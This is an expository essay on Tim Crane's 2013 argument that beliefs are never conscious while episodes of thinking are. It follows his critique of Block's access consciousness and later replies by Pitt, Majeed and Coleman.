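# Tim Crane's "Unconscious Belief and Conscious Thought" (2013) and what having beliefs requires

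## The question the paper set out to answer

"Unconscious Belief and Conscious Thought" is a 2013 paper in the philosophy of mind in which Tim Crane argues that a thought is conscious in the same sense as a pain, and that a belief is never conscious. Crane is Professor of Philosophy and Pro-Rector at Central European University, according to his speaker page at European Forum Alpbach. Before moving there in 2017, he taught at University College London and then held the Knightbridge chair of philosophy at Cambridge, according to his Academia Europaea page. The paper came out as a chapter of *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2013), a collection that Uriah Kriegel edited for Oxford University Press. Crane reprinted it in a volume of his own essays, *Aspects of Psychologism* (2014).

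Many mental states are about something. A person can believe that the shop is shut, fear the neighbour's dog, or wonder where the keys are. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality, a term that has nothing special to do with acting on purpose. Crane's précis of *Aspects of Psychologism* describes it as the direction of the mind upon its objects. The objects need not exist, so a child can hope to meet a unicorn. The content of a mental state is what it represents, for example that it will rain tonight. The attitude is the way someone holds that content. People can hold the same content with different attitudes, as when a farmer hopes that it will rain tonight, a camper fears it, and a forecaster believes it.

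Phenomenal consciousness is experience. Having a toothache and smelling coffee are examples, because there is something it is like to undergo them. Ned Block, the philosopher whose work Crane discusses at most length, says in *Concepts of Consciousness* (2002) that nobody can define phenomenal consciousness without circularity, only point to it with synonyms and examples. Crane does not try to define it either. He takes it for granted that consciousness exists and asks how conscious episodes, meaning mental events that take time, relate to mental states that are not conscious.

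His question starts from an oddity in how people talk. A throbbing toe and a thought about next month's rent have little in common. The throb has a place in the body, while the thought can be true or false and can follow from other thoughts. Yet people call both of them conscious. Crane asks whether the word means the same thing in the two cases, and his answer rests on three claims:

1. Block's notion of access consciousness, roughly a representation's being available for reasoning and action, makes sense only in terms of phenomenal consciousness.
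2. Beliefs are never phenomenally conscious, though episodes of thinking are.
3. Thoughts and experiences are conscious in a single sense, because both are episodes in the stream of consciousness.

Some of this depends on Crane's broad use of the word "phenomenal". Following its etymology, he applies it to whatever has to do with how things consciously appear, so a thought can be phenomenal without feeling like a sensation. Other philosophers, such as Michael Tye, hold that conscious thoughts have no experiential character beyond the images and sensations that may accompany them. Crane agrees with Kriegel, David Pitt and Galen Strawson that thoughts do have an experiential character of their own, but he says he will not argue for this view in the paper.

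The same looseness affects the phrase "phenomenal intentionality". Byrne (2013), in a review of *Phenomenal Intentionality*, points out that Kriegel uses it for the intentionality a state has purely in virtue of its experiential character, whereas Crane uses it for any intentionality that relates to how things appear. So when Crane says that conscious thought has phenomenal intentionality, he has not yet said that experience makes the thought about anything.

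### Two theories that fit half the cases

Some theories explain consciousness by qualia, which their defenders describe as intrinsic, private qualities of experience that do not represent anything. The standard example is the hurtfulness of a pain, and each kind of quale has its own sensory feel. This explanation may work for pains, but Crane points out that thinking about the causes of the current financial crisis has no particular sensory feel. A qualia theorist may insist that it feels like *something* to think about the crisis, but then "feels like something" just means "is conscious", which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

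An obvious objection is that thinking often comes with mental images and silent speech, which do have sensory qualities. Block mentions in a note that these might be all that makes a thought phenomenally conscious. Crane replies only at the end of his paper, where he argues that inner words might carry a thought's content but need not carry its attitude. Someone can silently say "the bank will survive" while judging that it will or merely hoping so, and need not add "I hope" in the second case. This is a good observation, but Crane himself says it needs fuller development. So far, it is only the start of an argument against a qualia theorist who appeals to imagery.

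Higher-order theories have the opposite trouble. In David Rosenthal's version, a mental state is conscious when its owner has a further thought that she is in that state, and hasn't reached that thought by inference or by watching her own behaviour. This is at least tempting as an account of conscious thought, because having a conscious thought seems to involve being conscious of the thought, and being conscious of something looks like a way of representing it. Crane disputes even this later in the paper. The account is much less tempting for pain, since many animals seem able to feel pain without being able to think about their own minds. In humans too, having a pain in the toe is normally enough to be aware of it, without also thinking about it.

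Block makes the same complaint with dogs and infants. He imagines two dogs in similar perceptual states, one of which also represents its own state. That dog is plausibly conscious, but this gives no reason to deny that the other is too. Peter Carruthers weakens the theory to require only a disposition to have the higher-order thought, but this does not help much, because an animal that cannot think about its mind has no such disposition. A higher-order theorist can still say that these animals have no conscious pains, or credit them with very simple thoughts about their own states. Crane does not argue against either reply. He relies on the reader to find the first incredible, and he takes it as obvious that many animals cannot have even simple thoughts about their own states.

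### Block's distinction

If one theory suits pains and another suits thoughts, the word "conscious" may be ambiguous. Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness is the best-known proposal of this kind. In 1995 Block counted a state as access-conscious if a representation of its content was poised for use as a premise in reasoning and for rational control of action and speech, a definition that doesn't mention experience.

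Block supports the distinction with cases where one kind of consciousness seems to occur without the other. In one case, someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. Block describes her as phenomenally conscious of the noise all along, but able to reason and talk about it only from noon.

Block's reverse case starts from blindsight. Patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can often guess correctly whether an X or an O has appeared there. Block imagines a "superblindsighter" who learns to prompt himself to guess, so that the knowledge that there is an X pops into his head without any visual experience. The perceptual state behind that knowledge would be access-conscious but not phenomenally conscious. No such patient seems to exist, and Block claims only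 that the case is conceivable.

Crane argues that Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness does not match the division between sensations and thoughts. Picturing a room while deciding where to put the sofa is a kind of thinking, and it is phenomenally conscious even if one reserves that term for sensory experience. Pains are available to memory and report, so they are also conscious in the access sense. Block would not object, since he lists thoughts among the things that can be phenomenally conscious and says that pain plays a rational role in guiding action, even in animals. Whatever its merits, the distinction does not answer Crane's question.

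Crane's deeper worry is whether access consciousness is a kind of consciousness in its own right. A state is access-conscious if it is poised for use, and being poised is a disposition, whereas consciousness is something going on. A swimmer can be poised to dive and never dive, and Crane has access to the money in his bank account when he is not touching it.

Tyler Burge had made a similar point with an example, which Stoljar discusses at length in *In Praise of Poise*. A person imagines a rainy night in Salisbury while his mind works on philosophy. The philosophical thoughts could be fully available for reasoning and still be unconscious until he turns to them. Block accepted that his definition was flawed because it made access consciousness, but not phenomenal consciousness, dispositional. He replaced "poised" with "broadcast", a term from Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, in which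 conscious representations are those the brain sends to many of its systems at once.

Crane thinks the word "broadcasting" brings the old problem back. Block explains broadcasting as the senses making representations available to "consuming systems", such as those for memory and classification, but those systems might never use the representations. Block also counts reportability as an element of access consciousness, and Crane asks whether a representation that nobody ever reports is conscious in any ordinary sense. Stoljar has much the same doubt. He allows that broadcasting may be an event, but "broadcast for free use" still seems to him to describe what *can* happen to a representation.

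This is a little unfair to Block. In discussing the drill, he says that access consciousness requires broadcasting, "not merely being available for use". According to a later survey on his website, *Theories of Consciousness*, the workspace account holds that perceptual information is available to all cognitive mechanisms once it has been broadcast. Availability is therefore a result of the broadcast, which is an event whether or not any mechanism uses the information. So Crane has not shown that Block is left with only a disposition.

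### What access brings about

Crane's positive proposal, however, does not depend on that criticism. If accessing a mental state means bringing something about, Crane says, the obvious candidate is a phenomenally conscious occurrence. Access is then a matter of bringing a mental state to phenomenal consciousness, and the account needs no second kind of consciousness.

For a mental state to be accessed, its content has to figure in the conscious episode it causes. Causing a change in experience is not enough, because many events in the brain do that without being conscious in any way. Crane's example is the belief that Mongolia had the second largest empire in history. Someone with this belief accesses it when its content comes before her mind, but she would not have accessed it if it had somehow just given her a headache.

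Block had already partly conceded this by allowing that access consciousness might be "parasitic on a core notion of P-consciousness" (P for phenomenal). He held that it would still be a kind of consciousness, just as a parquet floor is still a floor although it needs another floor beneath it. Crane welcomes the concession but rejects the idea of two layers of consciousness.

A defender of Block can agree that access brings something about, namely the arrival of a representation at the systems for reasoning, planning and speech. That arrival happens at a particular time, has causes and effects, and involves no experience. Crane replies that this describes information processing, and that the standard examples of cognitive information processing are all unconscious. Something has to distinguish the processing that deserves to be called "access-conscious" from the rest, and he cannot see what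 that would be other than a connection with experience.

The defender can point to a difference in how the information can be used. In ordinary blindsight, it influences the patient's guesses, but the patient does not use it as a premise in reasoning. Block cites the psychologist Anthony Marcel's remark that a thirsty patient will not reach for a glass of water in the blind field. The superblindsighter, however, could reason from what he knows. This is a real difference between two sorts of processing, and one can state it without mentioning experience, so Crane's reply is too quick if he means that there is no difference.

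But he needs only the weaker claim that this difference is not a difference in consciousness, and an example from Stoljar gives that claim some support. People sometimes work on a philosophical problem for weeks until the solution suddenly occurs to them. The relevant representations must have been doing something in the meantime, so the mind was using them while they were unconscious. If that is right, actual use does not make a representation conscious any more than availability does.

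Stoljar, however, appeals to attention rather than experience. He defines a state as access-conscious when its subject attends to its content closely enough to be poised to use it in thought and action. He accepts that other philosophers may define a different notion, with phenomenal consciousness in place of attention. So Crane's "obvious answer" has at least one alternative, and Crane's paper contains no argument against it.

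The superblindsighter case is less of a problem for Crane than it seems. Block grants that the patient's *thought* that there is an X is phenomenally conscious, and denies this only of the perceptual state behind it. Crane can accept that description almost word for word, as a case where an unconscious perceptual state gives rise to a conscious episode.

The harder case is Block's "zombie", a robot that is computationally identical to a person but has no experience. Block thinks that such a robot is conceivable and would be access-conscious. Crane has to say that nothing in it is conscious, however readily it can use its information. This is partly a dispute about the word "conscious", which Block admits he uses liberally. He defends his usage by pointing to neuroscience and to Freud, for whom a repressed mental image can be vivid but still unconscious because the person cannot access it.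 Crane's argument gives a good reason not to call the robot's processing consciousness, but no reason to think that the robot could not store information, reason from it and act on it.

A state that someone accesses can give rise to a conscious episode, and provide that episode's content, while remaining unconscious itself. Crane thinks this is true of every belief.

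## The 2013 argument that beliefs are never conscious

Other philosophers had already separated believing from thinking, and Crane names two of them in *The Unity of Unconsciousness* (2017). In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein wrote that "believing is not thinking" and called this a grammatical remark. Crane takes him to mean that it is a conceptual truth rather than a discovery about people's minds. Wittgenstein gives the example of sitting down on a chair. He believed that the chair would bear him, but the thought that it might collapse never crossed his mind. He accepted, though, that believing sometimes involves thought. For example, someone may have to struggle constantly to keep believing something about a friend in spite of everything the friend does.

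Kent Bach denied in 1981 that "occurrent believing" is believing at all. Philosophers use "occurrent" for what is happening at the moment and "dispositional" for a standing tendency to do or undergo something in certain conditions, as glass tends to break when hit. Bach reserved "believe" for the disposition and "think" for the episode, and he held that thinking something is neither necessary nor sufficient for believing it. Crane says that his own argument rests on the same idea. He makes explicit, as Bach had not, that a disposition that lasts through sleep cannot itself be conscious, although its exercise can be.

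Many philosophers speak as if some beliefs were conscious and others not. Christopher Peacocke used the notion of a conscious belief in his definition of belief. Crane sets out to refute the view that a conscious belief is an occurrent one.

### The argument from persistence

Suppose that Anna learns at school that Mongolia had the second largest empire in history. She hardly thinks about it for twenty years. Then a quizmaster asks which empire came second in size to the British one, and the answer occurs to her at once. It seems natural to say that she believed it all along and that her belief became conscious at the quiz. Crane accepts the first half of this description and rejects the second. His argument runs as follows:

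1. To believe something is to take it to be the case.
2. A belief must persist beyond the moment when someone acquires it, because it has to be there later to guide action and to serve reasoning and planning.
3. A "conscious belief" would be an occurrence, which exists only while it is going on.
4. That occurrence ends when the person attends to something else or falls asleep, so it cannot do what a belief must do.
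5. Therefore the occurrence is not a belief.

Step 1 is deliberately undemanding. A believer needs no concept of truth, or even of something's being the case, so fairly simple creatures can have beliefs. Perception also involves taking something to be the case, but only while the perceiving lasts. Crane points out that an organism limited to how things currently seem to it in perception would have to keep relearning every fact about its surroundings. He isn't sure any such creature exists, but people are clearly not like that.

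The comparison with glass explains why Crane does not treat the stored belief and the conscious episode as one thing. A vase can be fragile for years, but it breaks in a moment. The breaking manifests the fragility and is not itself another kind of fragility. Anna's thought at the quiz manifests her belief in the same way. The comparison fits best if beliefs are dispositions. Crane treats that view as familiar and does not argue for it, but steps 1 to 5 need only the weaker assumption that beliefs last.

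Crane's main evidence that beliefs persist is how people ordinarily talk about sleep. Nobody says that Anna loses her beliefs about Mongolia when she falls asleep. Defenders of conscious belief usually agree, since they use examples like this to show that unconscious beliefs also exist. Crane thinks they have missed that if persisting is essential to belief, it is essential to any conscious beliefs too. His argument requires that a sleeper literally has beliefs, which Pitt denies in *Conscious Belief* (2016).

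Crane finds further support in the way people talk about knowledge. Philosophers who speak of occurrent belief do not speak of occurrent knowledge, although knowledge often plays the same role in behaviour and reasoning. People can lose knowledge by forgetting, but not by falling asleep or thinking about something else. The point about vocabulary is weak by itself, because "occurrent" is a technical term and philosophers may never have needed it for knowledge. The fact about sleep is better evidence. On the usual view, anyone who knows something also believes it, so if Anna still knows the fact about Mongolia while she is asleep, she still believes it. This supports step 2, but it doesn't show that a lasting belief is never conscious.

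### Is this only a choice of words?

An opponent may feel that Crane has simply decided to reserve the word "belief" for the lasting state. Crane agrees that conscious episodes of judgement occur, so the opponent may ask why we shouldn't call them beliefs too, as long as we remember the difference.

Crane raises this objection himself and admits that it is notoriously hard to say when a dispute is merely verbal. He answers that the difference between episodes and persisting states is fundamental and metaphysical, since an episode of judgement ceases to exist when the person falls asleep and the persisting state does not. Calling them "belief1" and "belief2" would obscure this difference.

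Crane's answer is weak as it stands, because his opponent already accepts the difference. People use the word "marriage" for both an hour-long ceremony and the relationship that follows it, without much trouble. But the comparison also shows what is right in Crane's answer. Nobody thinks the ceremony is a very short marriage, or looks for the ingredient that turns a forty-year marriage into a ceremony, yet philosophers do look for the ingredient that turns an unconscious belief into a conscious one. If Crane is right, there is no such ingredient, and philosophers look for it because they use the same word for both.

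Crane does not object to every use of the phrase "occurrent belief". Graham Oddie calls a belief occurrent when its owner is consciously attending to it. Crane accepts this as a stipulation, but it can't help to explain consciousness, because it already contains the words "consciously attending". Byrne calls "occurrent belief" an oxymoron and doubts that Crane's objections will stop anyone from using it.

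Step 3 faces a more serious difficulty. Perhaps Anna has a single lasting belief that is conscious during the quiz and unconscious before and after, as a lamp is the same lamp whether it is on or off. Such a belief would persist through the night, as step 2 requires, and still be conscious some of the time. Crane says that one state cannot be both conscious and unconscious if a conscious belief is an occurrent one, but a philosopher who accepts the lamp comparison can deny that a conscious belief is an occurrent one.

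Crane would say that this philosopher has been misled by the adjective. He describes "occurrent" in "occurrent belief" as a sort of transferred epithet, as when people speak of a sleepless night although it was a person who didn't sleep. On his view, the episode of being aware of the belief is conscious, rather than the belief itself. But he is not quite consistent about what "conscious belief" means. In one place he says that a belief counts as "conscious" when it *can* come to consciousness, which would make Anna's belief conscious while she is thinking about lunch. Elsewhere he says that so-called conscious beliefs are really the episodes themselves, which fits his argument better. Either way, he has given an alternative description of the quiz, but he still needs a reason to prefer it to the lamp, and that reason has to come from his account of what consciousness is like.

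### States and occurrences

Crane uses "occurrence" for events and processes, which happen, take time, and usually have earlier and later parts. When he watches a bird catching a worm, the catching is an event and so is the watching. Halfway through, the bird may have seized the worm but not yet pulled it out of the ground. Some events may be instantaneous and so have no earlier and later parts, but they still happen.

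A state is a condition that something is in, such as having a certain height. Crane says it makes no sense to speak of the earlier or later part of a state, however long it lasts. If someone is six feet tall for forty years, the whole state is present at every moment of those years, even though the years themselves have a first half. Having a certain temperature is also a state, and a change in temperature is an occurrence in which one such state replaces another.

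Anna's belief about Mongolia is a state by this test, because she has the whole belief on any day in those twenty years. Her thought at the quiz, by contrast, begins after the question and is over by the next one.

Crane uses this distinction to explain William James's image of the stream of consciousness. James said that consciousness flows like a river and does not seem chopped up into bits, like a chain or a train. Crane takes the flow to be one event following another, as a cat's eating a mouse follows its catching the mouse. States can also follow one another, but a sequence of states seems to him more like a chain. On this view, a belief cannot be part of the stream because it is a state.

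Crane concedes that he cannot refute here the philosophers who think that events are nothing over and above states. Consciousness might consist of separate states that seem to flow, just as a film consists of separate still images that seem to show continuous motion. But his subject is what he calls the "apparent metaphysics" of how things seem, and he treats whether reality is ultimately made of states or of events as a further question. From within consciousness, anyone can appreciate the difference between the shape of a tree and a woodpecker's pecking at its bark.

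This caveat is hard to reconcile with his reply to the verbal objection, which relied on a fundamental metaphysical difference. Part of the argument survives. Even if Anna's thought at the quiz is really a rapid series of states, it lasts a few seconds and her belief lasts for decades, so they are still two things. The caveat does more to weaken Crane's case against the lamp comparison. If consciousness may consist of states, a lasting state might be among them for a while, and his only reason for ruling this out is that consciousness does not *seem* to be like that. He may be content with this, since he is writing about how consciousness seems, but "beliefs are never conscious" sounds like a stronger claim.

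Crane also uses the distinction to argue against explaining conscious belief in terms of beliefs about beliefs. D. H. Mellor proposed in the 1970s that consciously believing something is believing that one believes it. Suppose Anna believes that she believes that Mongolia had the second largest empire. Because this second belief is also a belief, it persists while she sleeps. On Mellor's proposal, she would then have a conscious belief about Mongolia during dreamless sleep. Adding a third belief about the second would not help, because it would persist too.

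This is a strong objection to Mellor. Crane also directs it at David Rosenthal, but it is less effective against him. Rosenthal explains consciousness by a higher-order *thought*, and if that thought is an episode, it can stop when Anna falls asleep. Kriegel describes a conscious belief as an occurrent belief accompanied by an occurrent belief about it, and he could respond similarly by calling both of them judgements. Crane would then need his other objections to higher-order theories, such as the one about animals in pain.

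### How a belief comes to mind

If Anna's belief stays unconscious, something else must be conscious when she answers the quizmaster. Crane says it is a thought, meaning an episode of thinking, not the proposition that someone thinks. The thought has the same content as her belief, but that is not enough to bring the belief to mind. She could have the same content in mind while wondering whether Mongolia came second, or while hoping that it did because she has already written it down. For her belief to come to mind, she must also be conscious of the attitude, that is, of accepting that Mongolia came second.

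Judgement is the central case of such thinking, and Crane distinguishes three situations in which it occurs:

- **Making up one's mind.** A reader who has no view about the size of empires compares some maps and concludes that Mongolia's was the second largest. Here the judgement is the forming of a belief. The reader might also find the maps unclear and suspend judgement.
- **Answering without effort.** Anna hears the question and the answer simply occurs to her. She forms no new belief. Beliefs also come to mind in this way when people need them to act.
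- **Working out what one already believes.** On a worse evening Anna can't immediately say which empire came second. She goes back over her school lessons until she has it. This takes effort, and philosophers often call it introspection, but it too reveals a belief that she already had. Drawing out a consequence of one's beliefs belongs here as well.

Crane compares forming a belief with forming an intention. A decision to visit Mongolia next summer is an event that may take only a second, but the resulting intention may last for months. The intention persists while the traveller sleeps, and it can come to mind when she sees a cheap flight. Few people would call the decision a brief "conscious intention", so the comparison makes his treatment of judgement and belief seem less odd.

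The two cases are also alike in that, as Crane notes, people can think they have formed a belief or an intention and later turn out not to have had it. This may be a better reason for separating judgement from belief than the argument from persistence, because here the judgement occurs and no belief follows. Crane gives no example, but Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes people who sincerely judge that all races are intellectually equal but tend to act as if their own were superior. He regards them as in-between cases, where it is not quite right to say either that they believe in equality or that they don't. So the example shows that sincere judgement does not guarantee full belief, but it is not a clear case of judgement without belief.

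Philosophers call the capacity behind all three situations "self-knowledge". Crane finds the term misleading, because the capacity is a person's special access to her own states of mind, not knowledge of a self. He also doubts whether this access is itself knowledge or only makes knowledge possible. He leaves the question of how anyone can have such access to a state that is not conscious for another occasion. This is a sizeable gap, because Anna can find out what she believes about Mongolia without observing her own behaviour, and Crane doesn't explain how she can do this if the belief is as unconscious as he says.

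Much conscious thinking involves no judgement. Crane's examples are speculating, wondering, imagining and planning. Anna might spend a train journey imagining how Europe would have turned out under Mongol rule, without wanting to commit herself to anything. Her beliefs about the empire's size and history shape what she imagines, but most of them never come to mind during the journey.

Crane's answer to the question about pains and thoughts is that both are episodes in the stream of consciousness. Being an occurrence is not enough to make something conscious, because digestion is an occurrence and is not conscious. His claim is about the structure of consciousness, and it leaves open what makes some episodes conscious and others not.

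### The result for phenomenal intentionality

On Crane's account, philosophers who look for phenomenal intentionality outside perception and sensation should stop looking for it in beliefs. Only episodes in the stream of consciousness have phenomenal character, or what an experience is like for its subject, and beliefs are not such episodes. There is nothing it is like for Anna to believe that Mongolia had the second largest empire, even during the quiz, though there is something it is like for her to think it.

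Crane uses the observation that inner words can occur without an attitude, such as judgment or hope, to argue that this character belongs to the thought itself. If judging that Mongolia came second is a different experience for Anna from hoping that it did, he takes the attitude to be part of what the thought is like. An opponent could attribute the difference to some other sensory experience, such as a flutter of nerves when she is only hoping.

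Byrne thinks this is a problem for Kriegel, who suggests that phenomenal intentionality is the source of all intentionality. If beliefs have no phenomenal character, it is pointless to appeal to their phenomenal character to explain how they come to be about anything. Kriegel might appeal instead to the phenomenal character of other mental states, so that Anna's belief would be about Mongolia because of the conscious thoughts it can give rise to. Byrne allows for a view of this kind but finds it unclear how anyone could motivate it.

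## Objections, replies and revisions from 2016 to 2022

The philosopher David Pitt thinks that experience gives thoughts their content, and he rejects Crane's conclusion rather than give up that idea. In a 2016 symposium on *Aspects of Psychologism*, he argued that believing is essentially a conscious episode. On his view, nobody literally believes anything during dreamless sleep, though sleepers keep a disposition to believe. Crane replied in the same issue of the journal.

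Pitt and Crane agree that there are conscious episodes of accepting something and unconscious states that outlast them, but Pitt thinks the belief is the episode, while Crane thinks it is the state.

### Momentary beliefs and lasting endorsements

Pitt asks why a belief has to last. Suppose a voter consciously accepts that an eccentric politician is a serious candidate, then changes her mind a minute later. If she acted on the thought during that minute, Pitt sees no reason to deny that she believed it. He also finds Crane's talk of storage puzzling. Crane says perception can form a belief, which the organism's mind can then store, and this makes it sound as if the belief was conscious before it was stored.

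Crane answers that coming to believe something is an event, but that this event is not itself a belief, just as coming to own a house is not the same as owning one. Signing the contract starts a period of ownership, but the signing does not continue throughout it. Similarly, a judgement can start a belief without anything moving from consciousness into a store, which resolves the puzzle about storage.

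The comparison also allows for very short beliefs, just as a speculator can own a house for an afternoon, though Crane doesn't discuss them. If the voter's acceptance guided what she did half a minute later, something must have lasted for that half minute, so Crane could agree that she had a belief. If nothing lasted, he would have to say that she judged without believing. He could accept that, though it is slightly odd, since people do say "for a moment I believed it".

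Pitt's next objection concerns Crane's description of belief as taking something to be the case, or accepting or endorsing a content. Endorsing seems to be an act, so it is hard to see how a state that lasts for twenty years could be an endorsing. Anna didn't spend those years repeatedly endorsing the claim about Mongolia.

Crane replies that these verbs can describe either a lasting state or an episode. A coffee drinker can for years take Italy to be the country that has perfected coffee, and someone at a tasting can take the wine in her mouth to be a New Zealand Pinot Noir. This seems right, and it answers the objection. But as Crane acknowledges, it doesn't support his own view either, because we can't tell which of the two should be called "belief" from a verb that applies to both.

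### The silent singer

Crane's evidence that beliefs persist was that people ascribe them to sleepers. Pitt accepts that people are right to talk this way but denies that what they say is literally true. People also say that a sleeping woman sings well, meaning that her singing is good when she sings. She may also be a dazzling conversationalist or have a Liverpool accent while she is silent.

Pitt also compares a sleeping brain to a hard drive that people say contains photographs. The drive holds no coloured shapes, only something that enables the computer to produce photographs on a screen or on paper. He thinks a sleeping brain contains beliefs only in the sense that the drive contains photographs. He allows that there is a stronger sense in which the sleeper believes what she affirmed while awake, compared with what she has never considered but would affirm if asked. Even so, he thinks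 she has only a disposition to believe.

Crane accepts that a belief is a disposition to have certain thoughts and experiences, provided that the same disposition also controls what the person does. He points out that Pitt's account leaves out this control over action. Unlike the singer's talent, which does nothing while she is silent, a belief can affect a person's actions while she is thinking about something else. Someone who believes that the bridge is closed will turn left on her way to the office even while thinking about lunch. Crane holds that if she is also disposed to tell a colleague about the bridge, and to think "it's closed" when a taxi driver suggests that route, one state underlies her action and both dispositions.

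Crane says that his dispute with Pitt is more than verbal. If Pitt accepts that a single unconscious state controls speech, conscious thought and action, Crane doesn't mind what Pitt calls it. But one state might control what people say and consciously think, while another controls their behaviour. If Pitt believes something like that, he and Crane disagree about how the mind is organised.

It is a good answer, but it concedes more than Crane did in 2013. Heedefended his use of the word "belief" then by appeal to a fundamental difference between states and episodes, whereas now he would concede the word to Pitt. The claim still in dispute also leaves open whether the state in question is ever conscious, since a single state could control speech, thought and action and still be conscious some of the time.

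### Three claims that cannot all be true

Pitt's other main objection is about content. He presents Crane with three claims:

1. Experience constitutes the content of conscious thoughts.
2. Beliefs and conscious thoughts can have the same content.
3. All beliefs are unconscious.

The first two claims imply that the content of Anna's belief about Mongolia is made of experience, while the third implies that she is not conscious of it. She would then have an experience that she does not experience, which Pitt thinks may be incoherent. He advises Crane to keep the first two claims and drop the third.

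Crane agrees that he can't hold all three, and he drops the first. He says the thesis that experience constitutes content is "not something I have ever endorsed". The thesis would be informative only if there were a notion of experience that we could understand without mentioning what the experience represents, and he doubts that there is one. When someone looks at a ripe tomato, the red seems to her to be on its surface, so describing what her experience is like already involves describing how it represents the tomato.

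Pitt had some reason to be surprised. In the 2013 paper, as Pitt quotes it, Crane says that conscious thoughts have a phenomenal intentionality "to call their own". Crane also refers to "my phenomenal intentionalism" in the same set of replies, when answering another critic, Farid Masrour, and says that the ultimate facts about intentionality involve facts about how things consciously appear.

The statements are nevertheless consistent, given Crane's broad use of "phenomenal". A thought's being about something can be part of how things appear to the thinker even if its content is not built out of some more basic experience. Every triangle has three sides and three angles, but the angles are not made of the sides. Crane thinks experience and representation belong together in roughly this way, while Pitt thinks one can explain representation in terms of experience.

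### The worldview

Crane's reply does not dispute Pitt's second claim, that beliefs and thoughts can have the same content. But in his presidential address to the Aristotelian Society in October of the same year, he argued that unconscious states do not have content in the way that conscious states do, which meant he now disagreed with two of Pitt's three claims. The address was published in 2017 as *The Unity of Unconsciousness*.

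Crane asks how many beliefs a person has. If beliefs are separate states distinguished by their contents, there ought to be an answer, even if nobody can find it. Yet 1,758,876 seems an absurd answer, though it would not be absurd as a count of the hairs on someone's head. Philosophers usually respond that people have some core beliefs and derive the others from them. Crane complains that nobody has said how to tell core beliefs from derived ones. He knows at once that he believes some houses are bigger than others, but it would be strange to call this one of his core beliefs.

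He then imagines three people on Westminster Bridge, looking at the Houses of Parliament:

- Alice is an expert on the British constitution.
- Bert grew up in the United States, uses "British" to mean "English", and thinks he is looking at the English Parliament.
- Carol does not distinguish parliament from government, and thinks that the government has its base in the building.

All three believe that this is the British Parliament, but they would draw such different conclusions from that belief that Crane finds it hard to see what single state they could share.

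Crane's solution is that each person has one large unconscious representation of the world, which he calls a worldview. It includes all the dispositions that go with what the person believes. When someone says "Bert believes that this is the British Parliament", she uses a proposition to model part of Bert's worldview, much as Rutherford used the solar system to model the atom. Models simplify, and this one captures which building Bert has in mind but leaves out his confusion about Britain. The same sentence can therefore also be true of Alice and Carol. It can also be literally true that a dog believes the cat went up the tree, although the dog knows nothing of what people know about trees.

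Sam, an art critic whom Crane borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is a harder case. Sam praises, buys and promotes his son's mediocre paintings. Crane adds that Sam declines a chance to nominate his son for a major prize in complete secrecy. Perhaps Sam doesn't think his son is a great artist, or perhaps he does but has too much integrity to help him in a secret ballot. Even a deathbed declaration of faith in the son's genius might be self-deception. Crane thinks there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether Sam believes in his son's greatness, because there are too many psychological facts about Sam, which do not all fit together, rather than too few.

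In 2013, Crane treated Anna's belief about Mongolia as a state with its own content, which her thought at the quiz shared. On his new account, there need be no separate state for that belief, only a worldview that a proposition about Mongolia models well. Crane had also distinguished making up one's mind from working out what one already believes. He now denies that there is a sharp line between them, because finding words for a confused opinion can settle what the opinion is. When he told Pitt that one dispositional state controls speech, thought and action, he presumably meant one state for each belief. On the worldview account, the claim has to be about the whole worldview. This makes it much less specific, and almost anyone could agree that speech and action both depend on how a person represents the world.

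The argument from persistence still works after these changes, since a worldview persists during sleep just as a single belief would. Crane also insists that the worldview is mental and not just a fact about the brain, because its purpose is to represent the world as it is.

### Is conscious thought any more definite?

Crane holds that conscious thoughts are generally more specific and determinate than the worldview behind them. In *The Relationship Between Conscious and Unconscious Intentionality*, Majeed accepts for the sake of argument that unconscious belief is indeterminate and asks why conscious thought should be any different. The only explanation he can find in Crane's address is that people put their thoughts into words, aloud or silently, and that words are more determinate than convictions.

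Majeed argues that this explanation works only if people literally think in words, so that an English sentence carries the thought. Introspection does not establish this, because it shows only that words are somehow involved in thinking. A lot of thinking also does not seem to need words. Majeed takes examples from Gilbert Harman, such as a chess player looking for a strategy and a painter wondering whether to put a dab of paint in a particular spot. He concludes that if Crane is right about the unconscious, conscious thought is probably indeterminate in much the same way.

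Crane may not need such a strong premise. He says that putting beliefs into words can make people's later dispositions more definite, which could be true whatever thoughts are made of. If Sam finally says to himself "the boy can't paint", he may stop buying the pictures. Crane also says that people can make a conscious judgement without asserting a sentence, though he doesn't explain what makes a wordless judgement definite.

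Crane's own example counts against him here. Alice, Bert and Carol could each silently say "that's the British Parliament" and still differ in all the same ways. If those differences make it wrong to look for a single belief state that all three share, they seem to make it equally wrong to look for a single shared thought. So Majeed's conclusion looks right, at least for thoughts that get their precision from words alone.

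### States in the stream, and beliefs at work outside it

Sam Coleman also thinks that conscious and unconscious content are alike, but he thinks that both can be determinate. In *The Ins and Outs of Conscious Belief* (2022), he disagrees with both sides of the 2016 exchange, arguing that beliefs can be conscious, which Crane denies, and that they can be unconscious, which Pitt denies. One attraction of this view is that a belief can become conscious and later stop being conscious, which neither Crane's view nor Pitt's allows.

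Crane argued that beliefs cannot be part of the stream of consciousness because they are states and the stream consists of events. Coleman replies that pain is plausibly a conscious state. Someone may have a headache all afternoon, but arguably the whole headache is there at three o'clock. He also proposes that a state can belong to the stream by being involved in an event. The experience of thinking something through can develop from moment to moment while the thought itself stays the same. That would fit William James's description of consciousness as flowing, and Coleman notes that James wrote as if the stream contained states.

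He also warns against assuming that anything "occurrent" must be an "occurrence". Something is occurrent if it is actually present rather than merely potential, but it need not be an event. A company's endorsement of a football team may last for years and is fully in force throughout. If accepting a proposition can be like that, Anna's acceptance could be both lasting and occurrent, and sometimes conscious as well.

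This makes it easier to compare a belief to a lamp that is sometimes on and sometimes off. Crane's argument from the structure of the stream of consciousness does not rule out the comparison. He has a better reply in his account of the worldview. If Anna's belief about Mongolia is not a separate state, then there is no separate state to become conscious. But this reply is only as strong as the worldview account, and Coleman could say that part of the worldview becomes conscious instead.

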